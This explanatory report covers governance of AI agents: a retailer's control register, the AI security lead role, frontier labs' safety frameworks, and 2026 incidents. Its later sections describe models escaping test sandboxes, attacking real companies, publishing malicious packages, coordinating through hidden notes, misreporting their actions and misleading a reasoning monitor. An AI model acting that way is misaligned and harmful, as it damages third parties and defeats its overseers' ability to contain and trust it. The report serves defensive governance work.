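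| The agent makes many small wrong refunds | Payment software stops all agent refunds once the day's total reaches £120,000 | Head of fraud prevention | The agent never paid out more than £120,000 in a day | Bank record, log of automatic stops | Totals checked daily; trial with a lowered cap quarterly |
| A customer gets someone else's data | Account system shows the agent only the account of the customer logged in to the chat | Head of customer systems | The agent opened no other account | Account log matched to login log; attempts to get another person's address | Logs matched daily; attempts monthly and at every model change |
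| Someone uses a leftover agent credential | Software disables unused agent credentials within 24 hours | Head of identity management | No agent credential worked more than 24 hours after it became unused | Inventory, list of live credentials, times of removal | List checked daily; trial login with removed credentials monthly |
| Staff cannot stop a misbehaving agent | Duty manager can block the agent's payments and account access within five minutes | Head of customer operations | Every halt and drill took effect within five minutes | Time of the order, times of the agent's last payment and last account access | Monthly drill, at night once a quarter |
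| A new model version behaves differently | Retailer stays on the tested version until the new one passes its own tests | Product manager for the agent | No untested version served customers | Version number in the logs, matched to test results | At every change; logs checked monthly |

With only the £500 limit in place, an agent that wrongly paid £499 on each of the day's 2,000 refunds would give away £998,000 without a single approval. The daily cap reduces that to £120,000. If refunds normally total about £80,000 a day, the cap will rarely affect real customers. After Christmas, the owner may need to raise it for a fortnight and record why.

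The 24-hour rule means nothing until "unused" is defined. The retailer could count a credential as unused when its agent retires or when 30 days pass without a login, and start the 24 hours then. If the forgotten test copy was idle, it would have lost its access within 31 days of its last login. If it was still logging in, only the inventory would catch it, so the daily check compares live credentials with the list of approved agents.

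The halt has to work without the agent's cooperation. When the duty manager gives the order, the payment software rejects everything that arrives under the agent's credential, and the account system closes its access. Refunds already in the queue go on hold, because closing the chat window alone would not stop them. Customers go to human staff. Engineers then save the logs before changing anything. Five minutes may be too slow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The daily cap helps here because it works even when no one is watching.

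The six rows limit how much damage the agent's mistakes can do and how long they can go on, but they don't make the agent more accurate. The agencies recommend this approach while methods for testing agents are immature, and TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A refund to the wrong person is hard to reverse once the money has left, so the retailer might also delay the agent's payments by an hour, though this would make customers slightly less happy.

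### What it costs, and what a small firm can leave out

The retailer can buy much of this. Vendors sell tools that find AI systems, filter prompts and store logs, and its existing identity software may be able to handle agents. It will probably have to build the refund rules and the halt itself, because they depend on how its payment and order systems work. A bought prompt filter reads everything customers type, so the retailer has to add the filter's vendor to the inventory as another supplier.

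Much of the remaining cost is staff time, and some of it is small. A one-hour monthly halt drill with four people takes 48 staff hours a year. Testing each new model version costs more, especially if the supplier changes models often, and a retailer that can't afford this testing should reconsider whether the agent is within its budget. The UK Code lets system operators consider cost and their own appetite for risk when choosing controls.

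A shop with 15 employees and a chatbot that recommends products can do without a risk team, an internal audit department, its own attack testers and a board report. It should still have a one-page list of its AI tools, a named person in charge, a rule about customer data, a separate login for the chatbot, the supplier's contact details, basic logs and a way to switch the chatbot off. Sotiropoulos also lets the frequency of checks vary with risk, so "regularly" can mean continuously for a high-risk system and once a year for a low-risk one. Withholding a permission is often the cheapest control. If the chatbot cannot pay anyone or open an account, the shop can drop the first three rows of the register.

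Critics complain, with some justification, that frameworks multiply paperwork. A company that sells in Britain, the EU and the US might have to answer to ETSI's 72 trackable principles, the Alliance's 18 domains and several NIST documents, some of which are still changing. The Alliance's guidelines also add unnecessary reading. Under the first control, on audit policy, they give providers six paragraphs of general advice and then repeat all six for customers. Writing policies on how to maintain policies leaves staff less time for security work such as finding forgotten credentials.

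The usual reply is that the documents overlap, so one piece of work can serve several of them. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says ETSI has mapped its standard to NIST's Profile, Singapore's guidelines and the EU's AI Act, and that this will lower businesses' compliance costs, but it gives no figures. The six agencies want companies to handle agents within their existing security arrangements, which should also avoid some duplication. The retailer could add one column to its register listing the matching item in each framework, and use the same halt drill as evidence for all of them.

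This answers the complaint for a company that controls its own records, but it helps less if each customer sends a different 200-question form. A mapping also shows only that two documents cover the same topic. When someone proposes a new document, the retailer can ask which control an employee would run differently because of it. If nobody can name one, the retailer can skip the document unless a law or contract requires it.

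## What does an AI security lead do, and where should the role sit?

Each row of the retailer's control register has an owner. The AI security lead is responsible for keeping the register up to date, noticing new risks and telling the board when a halt drill fails.

In 2023, ISACA thought a chief of artificial intelligence might be premature. It suggested instead that an analyst or project manager track AI and keep a history of the company's use of it, including mistakes and wasted effort. In its current guidance on the EU's AI Act, ISACA asks the lead to track the AI tools in use and the company's broader approach to AI. Neither version gives the lead the power to stop anything, so an analyst in this position could have found the forgotten test copy of the refund agent but would have had to ask someone else to disable its key.

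That is enough for the shop with 15 employees. A company whose agent pays out money needs a lead with more authority.

### The duties

Suppose the retailer's head of customer operations wants the refund agent to change delivery addresses as well. The lead records the proposal in the inventory, then runs a threat-modelling session with the engineers and the fraud team. Someone who has broken into a customer's account could order a laptop on the saved card and ask the agent to send it elsewhere. The agent could also misread a flat number. The group decides that the order system should show the customer the new address and make the change only after the customer enters a code from their phone.

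This becomes a new row in the control register, and the head of customer systems owns it. The lead follows up with the owner if a test is overdue, but doesn't run the control. The lead approves a trial on 5 percent of orders if the code works in testing, and blocks the launch if it doesn't.

The lead also deals with the model's supplier on security. For the new feature, the lead asks whether the supplier has tested the model with tools that change records. Purchasing staff negotiate the contract, and the lead writes its security terms.

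If parcels start going to strangers, the duty manager halts the agent and the lead takes charge of the investigation. The lead has the engineers save the logs, tries to find out whether an attacker was involved, and brings in legal and privacy staff if customers' data may have leaked. Between incidents, the lead keeps the records that auditors will need. Each quarter, the lead reports to the board on failed controls, overdue repairs and any launch that went ahead against the lead's advice.

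The power to block a launch needs the most careful wording. If the lead can only advise, the head of customer operations can switch on the new feature before Christmas and promise to fix the code in January. But a lead with an absolute veto may block too much, because the lead is blamed for incidents and gets no credit for useful products, and staff may then stop telling the lead about new tools. A reasonable compromise is to let the lead block any launch, but allow one named executive to overrule the decision in writing, with a copy to the board.

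### Who decides, who advises and who checks

The lead can't judge all of this alone. ISACA's 2023 list of people to involve covers cybersecurity, data privacy, confidentiality, legal, procurement, risk and audit. Procurement is easy to overlook, but it often sees the contract for a new AI tool before the security team hears of it. Auditors can tell the group what evidence they will want later, but they should not vote on launches because they may have to examine those decisions. ISACA's guidance on the AI Act also suggests a governance committee for matters that staff escalate. At the retailer, this could be the same group, chaired by a senior executive.

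A group like this can discuss a decision for weeks without anyone making it. Software Improvement Group, a consultancy that includes an "AI security lead" in its own list of roles, recommends a RACI matrix. This is a table of who does each task, who is accountable for it, whom they consult and whom they inform. The retailer could use a simpler version:

| Decision | Who decides | Who advises | Who checks |
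|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent | AI security lead; the chief operating officer can overrule in writing | Security, privacy, legal, procurement and risk | Risk team confirms before launch that the conditions are in place; internal audit later examines a sample of approvals |
| A waiver from policy | Chief operating officer, for at most 90 days | AI security lead and the owner of the affected control | Risk team confirms that the waiver ended on time; internal audit looks for unrecorded ones |
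| An emergency halt | Duty manager, alone and at once | Nobody beforehand; the lead and engineers once the agent has stopped | Risk team reviews each halt and drill; internal audit observes some drills |

Waivers are mainly about how much risk the business wants to accept, so the executive who benefits from the risk should have to sign for it, and the lead doesn't decide. The duty manager can halt the system without anyone's permission because the lead may be asleep. A false alarm slows the retailer's customer service for an hour or so, but if the company punishes a manager for one, the next manager will wait too long. Restarting is less urgent, so the lead makes that decision.

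### What ISACA's poll found about accountability

Many professionals could not fill in the last row for their own employer. In ISACA's 2026 AI Pulse Poll of more than 3,400 professionals, 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent thought it would take longer (ISACA, 2026). In the full results, 39 percent did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. Only 12 percent reported a regularly tested process, so most of the people who expected to stop a system within an hour probably had no such test to support that.

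The poll also asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm. Twenty-eight percent named the board or executives, 18 percent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 percent the chief information security officer (CISO). Another 20 percent did not know. The split among the first three answers may be harmless, since companies arrange these duties differently and a board can be responsible for a job that the CISO carries out. The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because a person who finds a problem needs to know whom to call.

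Tamim Ahmed, whom ISACA quotes on the poll, argues that a company should be able to say quickly who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast. An acceptable-use policy doesn't cover any of this.

All these answers are professionals' impressions of their employers. ISACA's press release says 43 percent have "high confidence" that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, but its blog post on the same poll uses the weaker phrase "completely or fairly confident".

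ISACA has a commercial interest in the subject too. Its announcements of the results promote its AI courses and three new credentials, and its April 2026 newsletter offered exam practice questions to non-members for $349. The figures may still be right, but a company would learn more about its own readiness by running a drill and timing how long it takes to halt an AI system.

### Why the lead should not audit the controls

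The lead should test controls often, but these tests cannot replace an audit of any control the lead designed. The payment rule described earlier let two refunds of £300 through on one order. A designer who never thought of split refunds would probably leave them out of the test too. If the designer did find the flaw, they would have to report their own mistake to the board, perhaps just before a pay review.

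Under the three-lines model, internal audit does the final check, and a lead who moves to the audit department can't start by examining their old register.

Whoever prepares the evidence can decide what the auditors see, so the lead should give the auditors read-only access to the bank record and the logs, explain what the entries mean, and let them choose which weeks to examine. In a small firm without auditors, a manager from another department can do a basic version of this check in an afternoon.

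### Skills and credentials

Few companies have had an AI security lead for long, so employers mostly adapt job descriptions from related roles. NIST's NICE framework, a common vocabulary for cybersecurity jobs, sets out tasks and the knowledge and skills each one needs. Employers can build a job description from these tasks. The framework lists managing a system's security, assessing its controls and responding to incidents as separate work roles. The retailer would start with its list of duties, mark those its security staff can already do, and hire or train for the rest. For most deployers, the gaps will be in knowledge of how models fail and how agents use permissions.

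The best-known advertisement for a related job is OpenAI's, from December 2025, for a head of preparedness. The Preparedness team assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Fortune (2025) reported that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, warned it would be stressful. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman*, the new head would be responsible for the whole preparedness strategy, lead the development of tests for dangerous capabilities, oversee safeguards in all the main risk areas and refine the company's framework for managing those risks.

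In its *Head of Preparedness* posting, OpenAI asked for someone who had experience with rigorous evaluations of complex technical systems and was comfortable making high-stakes technical judgements under uncertainty. It also wanted them to be able to get different groups to agree on safety decisions while still shipping work on tight timelines. Experience in threat modelling, cybersecurity or biosecurity was only a bonus, so OpenAI was evidently looking for a decision-maker who could rely on specialists. It advertised separately for one such specialist, a threat modeller, whose duties include maintaining threat models for every kind of misuse and for loss of control, and working with technical staff so that the company's tests cover the severe risks.

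A retailer should not copy these advertisements, because its lead will not have to judge whether a model can help build a weapon. The lead will need to know how staff accounts work, what the privacy rules require and how to read a supplier's contract. Both jobs require making decisions under uncertainty. A lead who won't approve anything without complete evidence will block every launch, and managers will soon find ways around the process.

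ISACA offers a credential for this work, Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM). It covers AI governance and programme management, AI risk management, and AI technologies and controls. Applicants must already hold one of two established security qualifications, CISM or CISSP. They must also pass an exam, then renew the credential every three years, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification* page, part of a US government database of occupations. ISACA's *Six Reasons to Leverage COBIT for AI Systems Governance* describes a separate auditing credential, Advanced in AI Audit, for people with audit or accounting qualifications.

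The AAISM certificate shows an employer that a candidate has a background in security management and has studied how AI changes it. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* goes further and says the certificate lets holders demonstrate the ability to implement AI solutions while identifying and mitigating the risks. An exam is weak evidence of that, because it can't show whether the candidate would block a launch that a senior colleague badly wants, or stay calm when an agent is sending money to strangers in the middle of the night. Holders also renew the certificate only every three years, which is a long time in this field, and it gives them no authority inside the company.

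Employers can test some of this directly. The retailer could give each candidate the proposal to let the agent change addresses, leave out one important fact, and ask for a decision within an hour. A good candidate would notice what is missing and either approve a limited trial or say exactly what would have to change before approving it.

### Where the role should sit

Most deployers would do best to put the lead under the CISO. Several controls on the refund agent depend on staff accounts, logs and incident procedures that the CISO's team already manages, and a single halt procedure is easier to practise than two. The main drawback is that security teams are used to looking for intruders. When an agent deletes a database by itself, as in the PocketOS incident, they may treat it as a software fault and pass it to another team.

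Security teams may also hear about AI projects too late. In a survey of more than 1,800 cybersecurity professionals, ISACA (2024) found that 45 percent had no involvement in developing, onboarding or implementing AI, and only 35 percent helped write their employer's AI policy. The survey is two years old, and much has changed since. Where security teams are still left out, a lead who reports to the CISO will need a rule that no AI project gets a budget until the lead has seen it.

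A chief AI officer, where a company has one, hears about projects first, so a security lead in that office can influence a design while it is still easy to change and can talk to the engineers every day. However, companies usually appoint a chief AI officer to get more use out of AI. The lead would have to ask the boss to delay the boss's own project while depending on that boss for a pay rise. This can work if the lead can go to the board without going through the chief AI officer, and if someone outside the office can confirm or overturn a decision to block a project.

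A risk department gives the lead more distance from the people who want to launch. Its staff are used to comparing unlike dangers and recording who accepted which risk. ISACA's *The Changing Role of Risk Practitioners in Owning and Explaining AI Risk* describes risk professionals moving from "passive reviewers to active stewards", though this is promotional text for a paper on why they need advanced AI skills. If the lead takes active stewardship as far as designing and running controls, the risk department can no longer challenge those controls from outside. The department may also lack the access and technical knowledge to halt an agent. A company that chooses this option should have engineers elsewhere build and run the controls.

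There is little evidence on which arrangement prevents more incidents, so the choice depends on where a company's skills and conflicts of interest lie. A bank whose risk staff already check its credit models might reasonably put the lead in the risk team. The retailer has a small risk team and a competent CISO, so it should put the lead under the CISO and give the lead a written right to take disputes to the board.

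At a frontier developer, no single office covers the whole job. The head of security protects the model weights and the network, while the head of safety studies what the model might do. An AI security lead who works alongside them can deal with risks that fall under both. For example, a model might escape from a test environment because of its own behaviour, a badly configured network or both. But with three senior people involved, each may assume that another is handling the problem.

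According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI placed its head of preparedness within its Safety Systems organisation, to set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. These duties gave the role a direct part in launch decisions. Its placement also meant that it could change whenever the company rearranged its safety teams, which happened within months.

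### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team

The post had already changed hands before the advertisement. In 2025 the journalist behind Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had taken over as head of Preparedness the previous July and had quietly stepped down some weeks before the report. Dylan Scandinaro became the next permanent head in February 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

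In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised the layers above that job. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is the usual argument for putting a lead close to the builders. The usual objection also applies, because the executive in charge of safety is now responsible for delivering research too.

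In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The report came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin argues that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

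An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin's updated article says that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and acknowledges that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said that, as Engadget understood it, the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer led it. The Italian news agency Adnkronos' account of the original report, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, says that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself.

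In both accounts, specialists in each kind of risk carry on with their work, and the accounts differ mainly on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's version also addresses the complaint that nobody has the whole picture, since Jain would have it. But Jain is also responsible for the rest of safety, while the head of preparedness had only this job. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not previously named the executive this work reported to, so in early August an outsider could not have learned from the company's public statements who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks.

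OpenAI went through a lot of change in one summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four departures from senior safety, ethics and mission roles, and cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. People who leave can take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a threshold has its current value or which test the last model only just passed. None of this shows that a safeguard lapsed, and OpenAI may have handed over every duty properly in private.

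Dividing the work by subject also makes some risks harder to assign. A model that hacks out of a test environment to improve itself is a problem for both the cybersecurity leader and the self-improvement leader. Each could evaluate their own part well without anyone testing the combination. A named person has to be responsible for that combined test, and for the decision if the two leaders disagree about releasing the model.

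An ordinary company can lose an owner in the same way. If the retailer merged its fraud team into payments, the daily cap of £120,000 would still be assigned to the head of fraud prevention, a post that no longer existed. The software would keep enforcing the cap, but nobody would run the quarterly trial or raise the limit after Christmas. The lead should compare the register with the staff list every month. Before a reorganisation takes effect, each departing owner should sign over their controls, open waivers and overdue repairs to a named successor. The successor should run each test once while the old owner is still there to answer questions.

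## How do frontier developers run their programmes, and which controls failed in 2026?

A frontier developer has to write rules for models whose abilities nobody knows until the company tests them, whereas the retailer's control register covers one agent with a capped daily payout. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Testing is therefore part of the security programme, and in 2026 it also produced the best-known failures. While several companies were measuring how well their models could hack, the models broke into real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

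### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's own policy for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies two thresholds to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could open new routes to severe harm, in which case OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

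At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee can also delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. So the leadership or the committee can stop a release, but the advisory group, unlike the retailer's lead, can't.

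In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the rules in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach, and the new one applies parts of it to specific legal duties. OpenAI's firmest promise in the new document is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and it "may" consult outside experts but doesn't have to. Its deadlines are easier to check, since it must publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons, and reassess the framework at least once a year. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so these promises carry more legal weight than similar ones in a voluntary policy.

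Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This limits the reasons a director can give for a decision, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models.

OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Sam Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The case is some evidence that internal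 safety tests can stop a release, at least when the model would also serve users poorly.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 no longer makes that promise unconditionally, because Anthropic argues that the world may be less safe if one careful company stops while others carry on. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

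Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months that describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and how well the safeguards work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats. Anthropic has promised to grade its progress in public, but missing a goal doesn't break the policy. The policy requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only under certain conditions, which depend on how capable the models are and how much Anthropic has cut from the public version. In February, Anthropic said its models did not yet meet those conditions.

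The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, can hold a model back. They answer to the board, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses some of the board's members.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, staff prepare a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. Internal councils review the case and can withhold approval. The framework's security levels are recommendations, and Google says their value to society depends on other developers adopting similar ones.

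Under all three companies' frameworks, only people who work for the company or sit on its board can stop a release. Outside reviewers have no vote, though a regulator may have powers of its own.

### RAND's five security levels

The frameworks also cover theft of model weights. The usual standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by RAND, a US research institute. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each based on the attacker it should withstand.

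| Level | Attacker | Rough resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or a disloyal insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
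| SL5 | One of the very best state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5, to a billion dollars. An attacker with that much money can collect security flaws that nobody else knows about, recruit employees and tamper with equipment before the company buys it. Isolating the weights from every network would help, but a company that sells access to its model has to run the weights on thousands of machines that serve customers. Nevo and colleagues concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

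Companies aim lower for now. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on the capability. These levels measure how hard it is for an attacker to get at the weights, but in the summer of 2026 models got out of their test environments and into other people's systems.

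### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a breakout, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the environments. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open.

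The models then attacked real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's systems.
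- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. A fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group it had asked to investigate. The first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An auditor would have asked at the start how Anthropic knew its list of runs was complete.

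Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it thought these were mainly operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic regrets relying on what Claude said it believed, because a model's account of its own reasons needs checking like any other claim.

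A better-behaved model would have done less harm, but an environment without internet access would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic accepts this too.

### The check that nobody made

Anthropic stated in the instructions for the runs that the test environment could not reach the internet, but apparently no one had tested this control. The company blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and each side could easily have assumed that the other had checked.

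The check takes a few minutes. Before the first run, an engineer starts the environment exactly as the model will receive it. On every machine the model can use, the engineer runs a script that tries to contact a company-owned web server on the public internet, then looks at the server's log. If a request has arrived, the environment is open and the test doesn't start. The engineer should also confirm that the script can reach the server from an ordinary office computer, because a broken script would give the same result as a sealed environment. Settings change, so someone should repeat the check before every evaluation, or software should run it automatically and block the model from starting if the check fails.

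Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, and to confirm that the task has a solution. Anthropic wants the instructions to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet, and wants a monitor to stop any run that goes outside its scope.

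The omission is striking because Anthropic had already done so much security work that spring. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. The retailer made a similar but smaller mistake when it forgot the test copy of its refund agent.

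Monitoring would have caught some of the attacks. Anthropic replayed them and found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's own reasoning isn't independent of that model, so it is a poor second layer if the isolation fails.

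### OpenAI's July incident

OpenAI's case was harder to prevent. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested its sandbox, the isolated computer on which a model's actions run. But the sandbox could reach one shared internal service, which supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. AI agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to escape the sandbox. They also used it to leave each other notes, so agents that were supposed to work alone began to share discoveries and divide up the work.

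Warning signs appeared weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first reached the internet by exploiting the service on 26 May, and an internal team noticed disallowed access at around the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July under the agents' activity. After finding that someone had taken administrator control of it, OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

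The isolation failed first, but OpenAI had other chances to prevent the damage. It already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Staff had also seen the agents' message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance and allowed the tests to restart while the agents still had a reason to look for a way out.

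The test itself was part of that reason. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Some of Anthropic's runs went wrong in the same way, when Claude couldn't reach its intended target and looked elsewhere. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a lot of time to probe its containment for weaknesses, so checking that each task has a solution is a security measure as well as good test design.

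The governance documents were little help here. OpenAI's May framework mainly covers models the company deploys externally, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never meant to release. A Critical designation would have required safeguards during development, but the prototype cannot have had one, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls a later model, Astra, the first to receive it. The May framework also lists sandboxing with restricted outgoing connections "by default" among OpenAI's security measures. That may have described the design correctly, but the control wasn't working. Agents had got through to the internet two days before OpenAI published the framework.

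### The other cases

Meta and Google also had incidents, and both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents had internet access by design. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in these tests, including reusing a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. Checking for an open connection would not have helped, because everyone already knew about it. The missing controls were explicit instructions about what the agents could and couldn't do online, and a monitor able to stop the run.

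OpenAI had another escape on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Its direct requests to the internet failed, but it discovered that the service that looks up website addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The harm was trivial compared with July, but the escape happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its isolation.

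| Incident | What the company relied on | What was true | A check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | The test machines had no internet access | A misconfiguration had left it open | Contact the company's own outside server from each test machine |
| OpenAI, July | The sandbox could reach only approved services | One of those services could pass requests to the internet | Have skilled attackers or capable models try to get out through each service |
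| OpenAI, September | The model in training had no live internet access | The address look-up service could reach the internet | Look up an address that only the company's own outside server can answer, then read that server's log |

The checks for the first and last rows take little effort, and a company could automate them this week. Finding the July flaws would have taken a lot of effort from testers as capable as the agents, and even they might have missed them. That is the best argument for a second control that doesn't depend on the first.

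### OpenAI's pauses and the August rules

OpenAI ended the July tests within a day of tracing the activity to them, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. Separately, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

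OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced a bigger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. The reasons were the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

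The post also set out new rules. Code written by a model must run in stronger isolation, and OpenAI designed its networks so that breaking one part should not be enough to reach the internet. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all tool use. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

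OpenAI requires the monitoring, but it only "aims" to meet the alert time and only "expects" staff to pause. In the September escape, the monitoring system noticed the agent's behaviour in under 15 minutes, well within the target, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but didn't. Business Standard reports that this caused confusion about whether the run was supposed to stop, and that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The 30-minute rule seems meant for cases like an agent on the internet. If it applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

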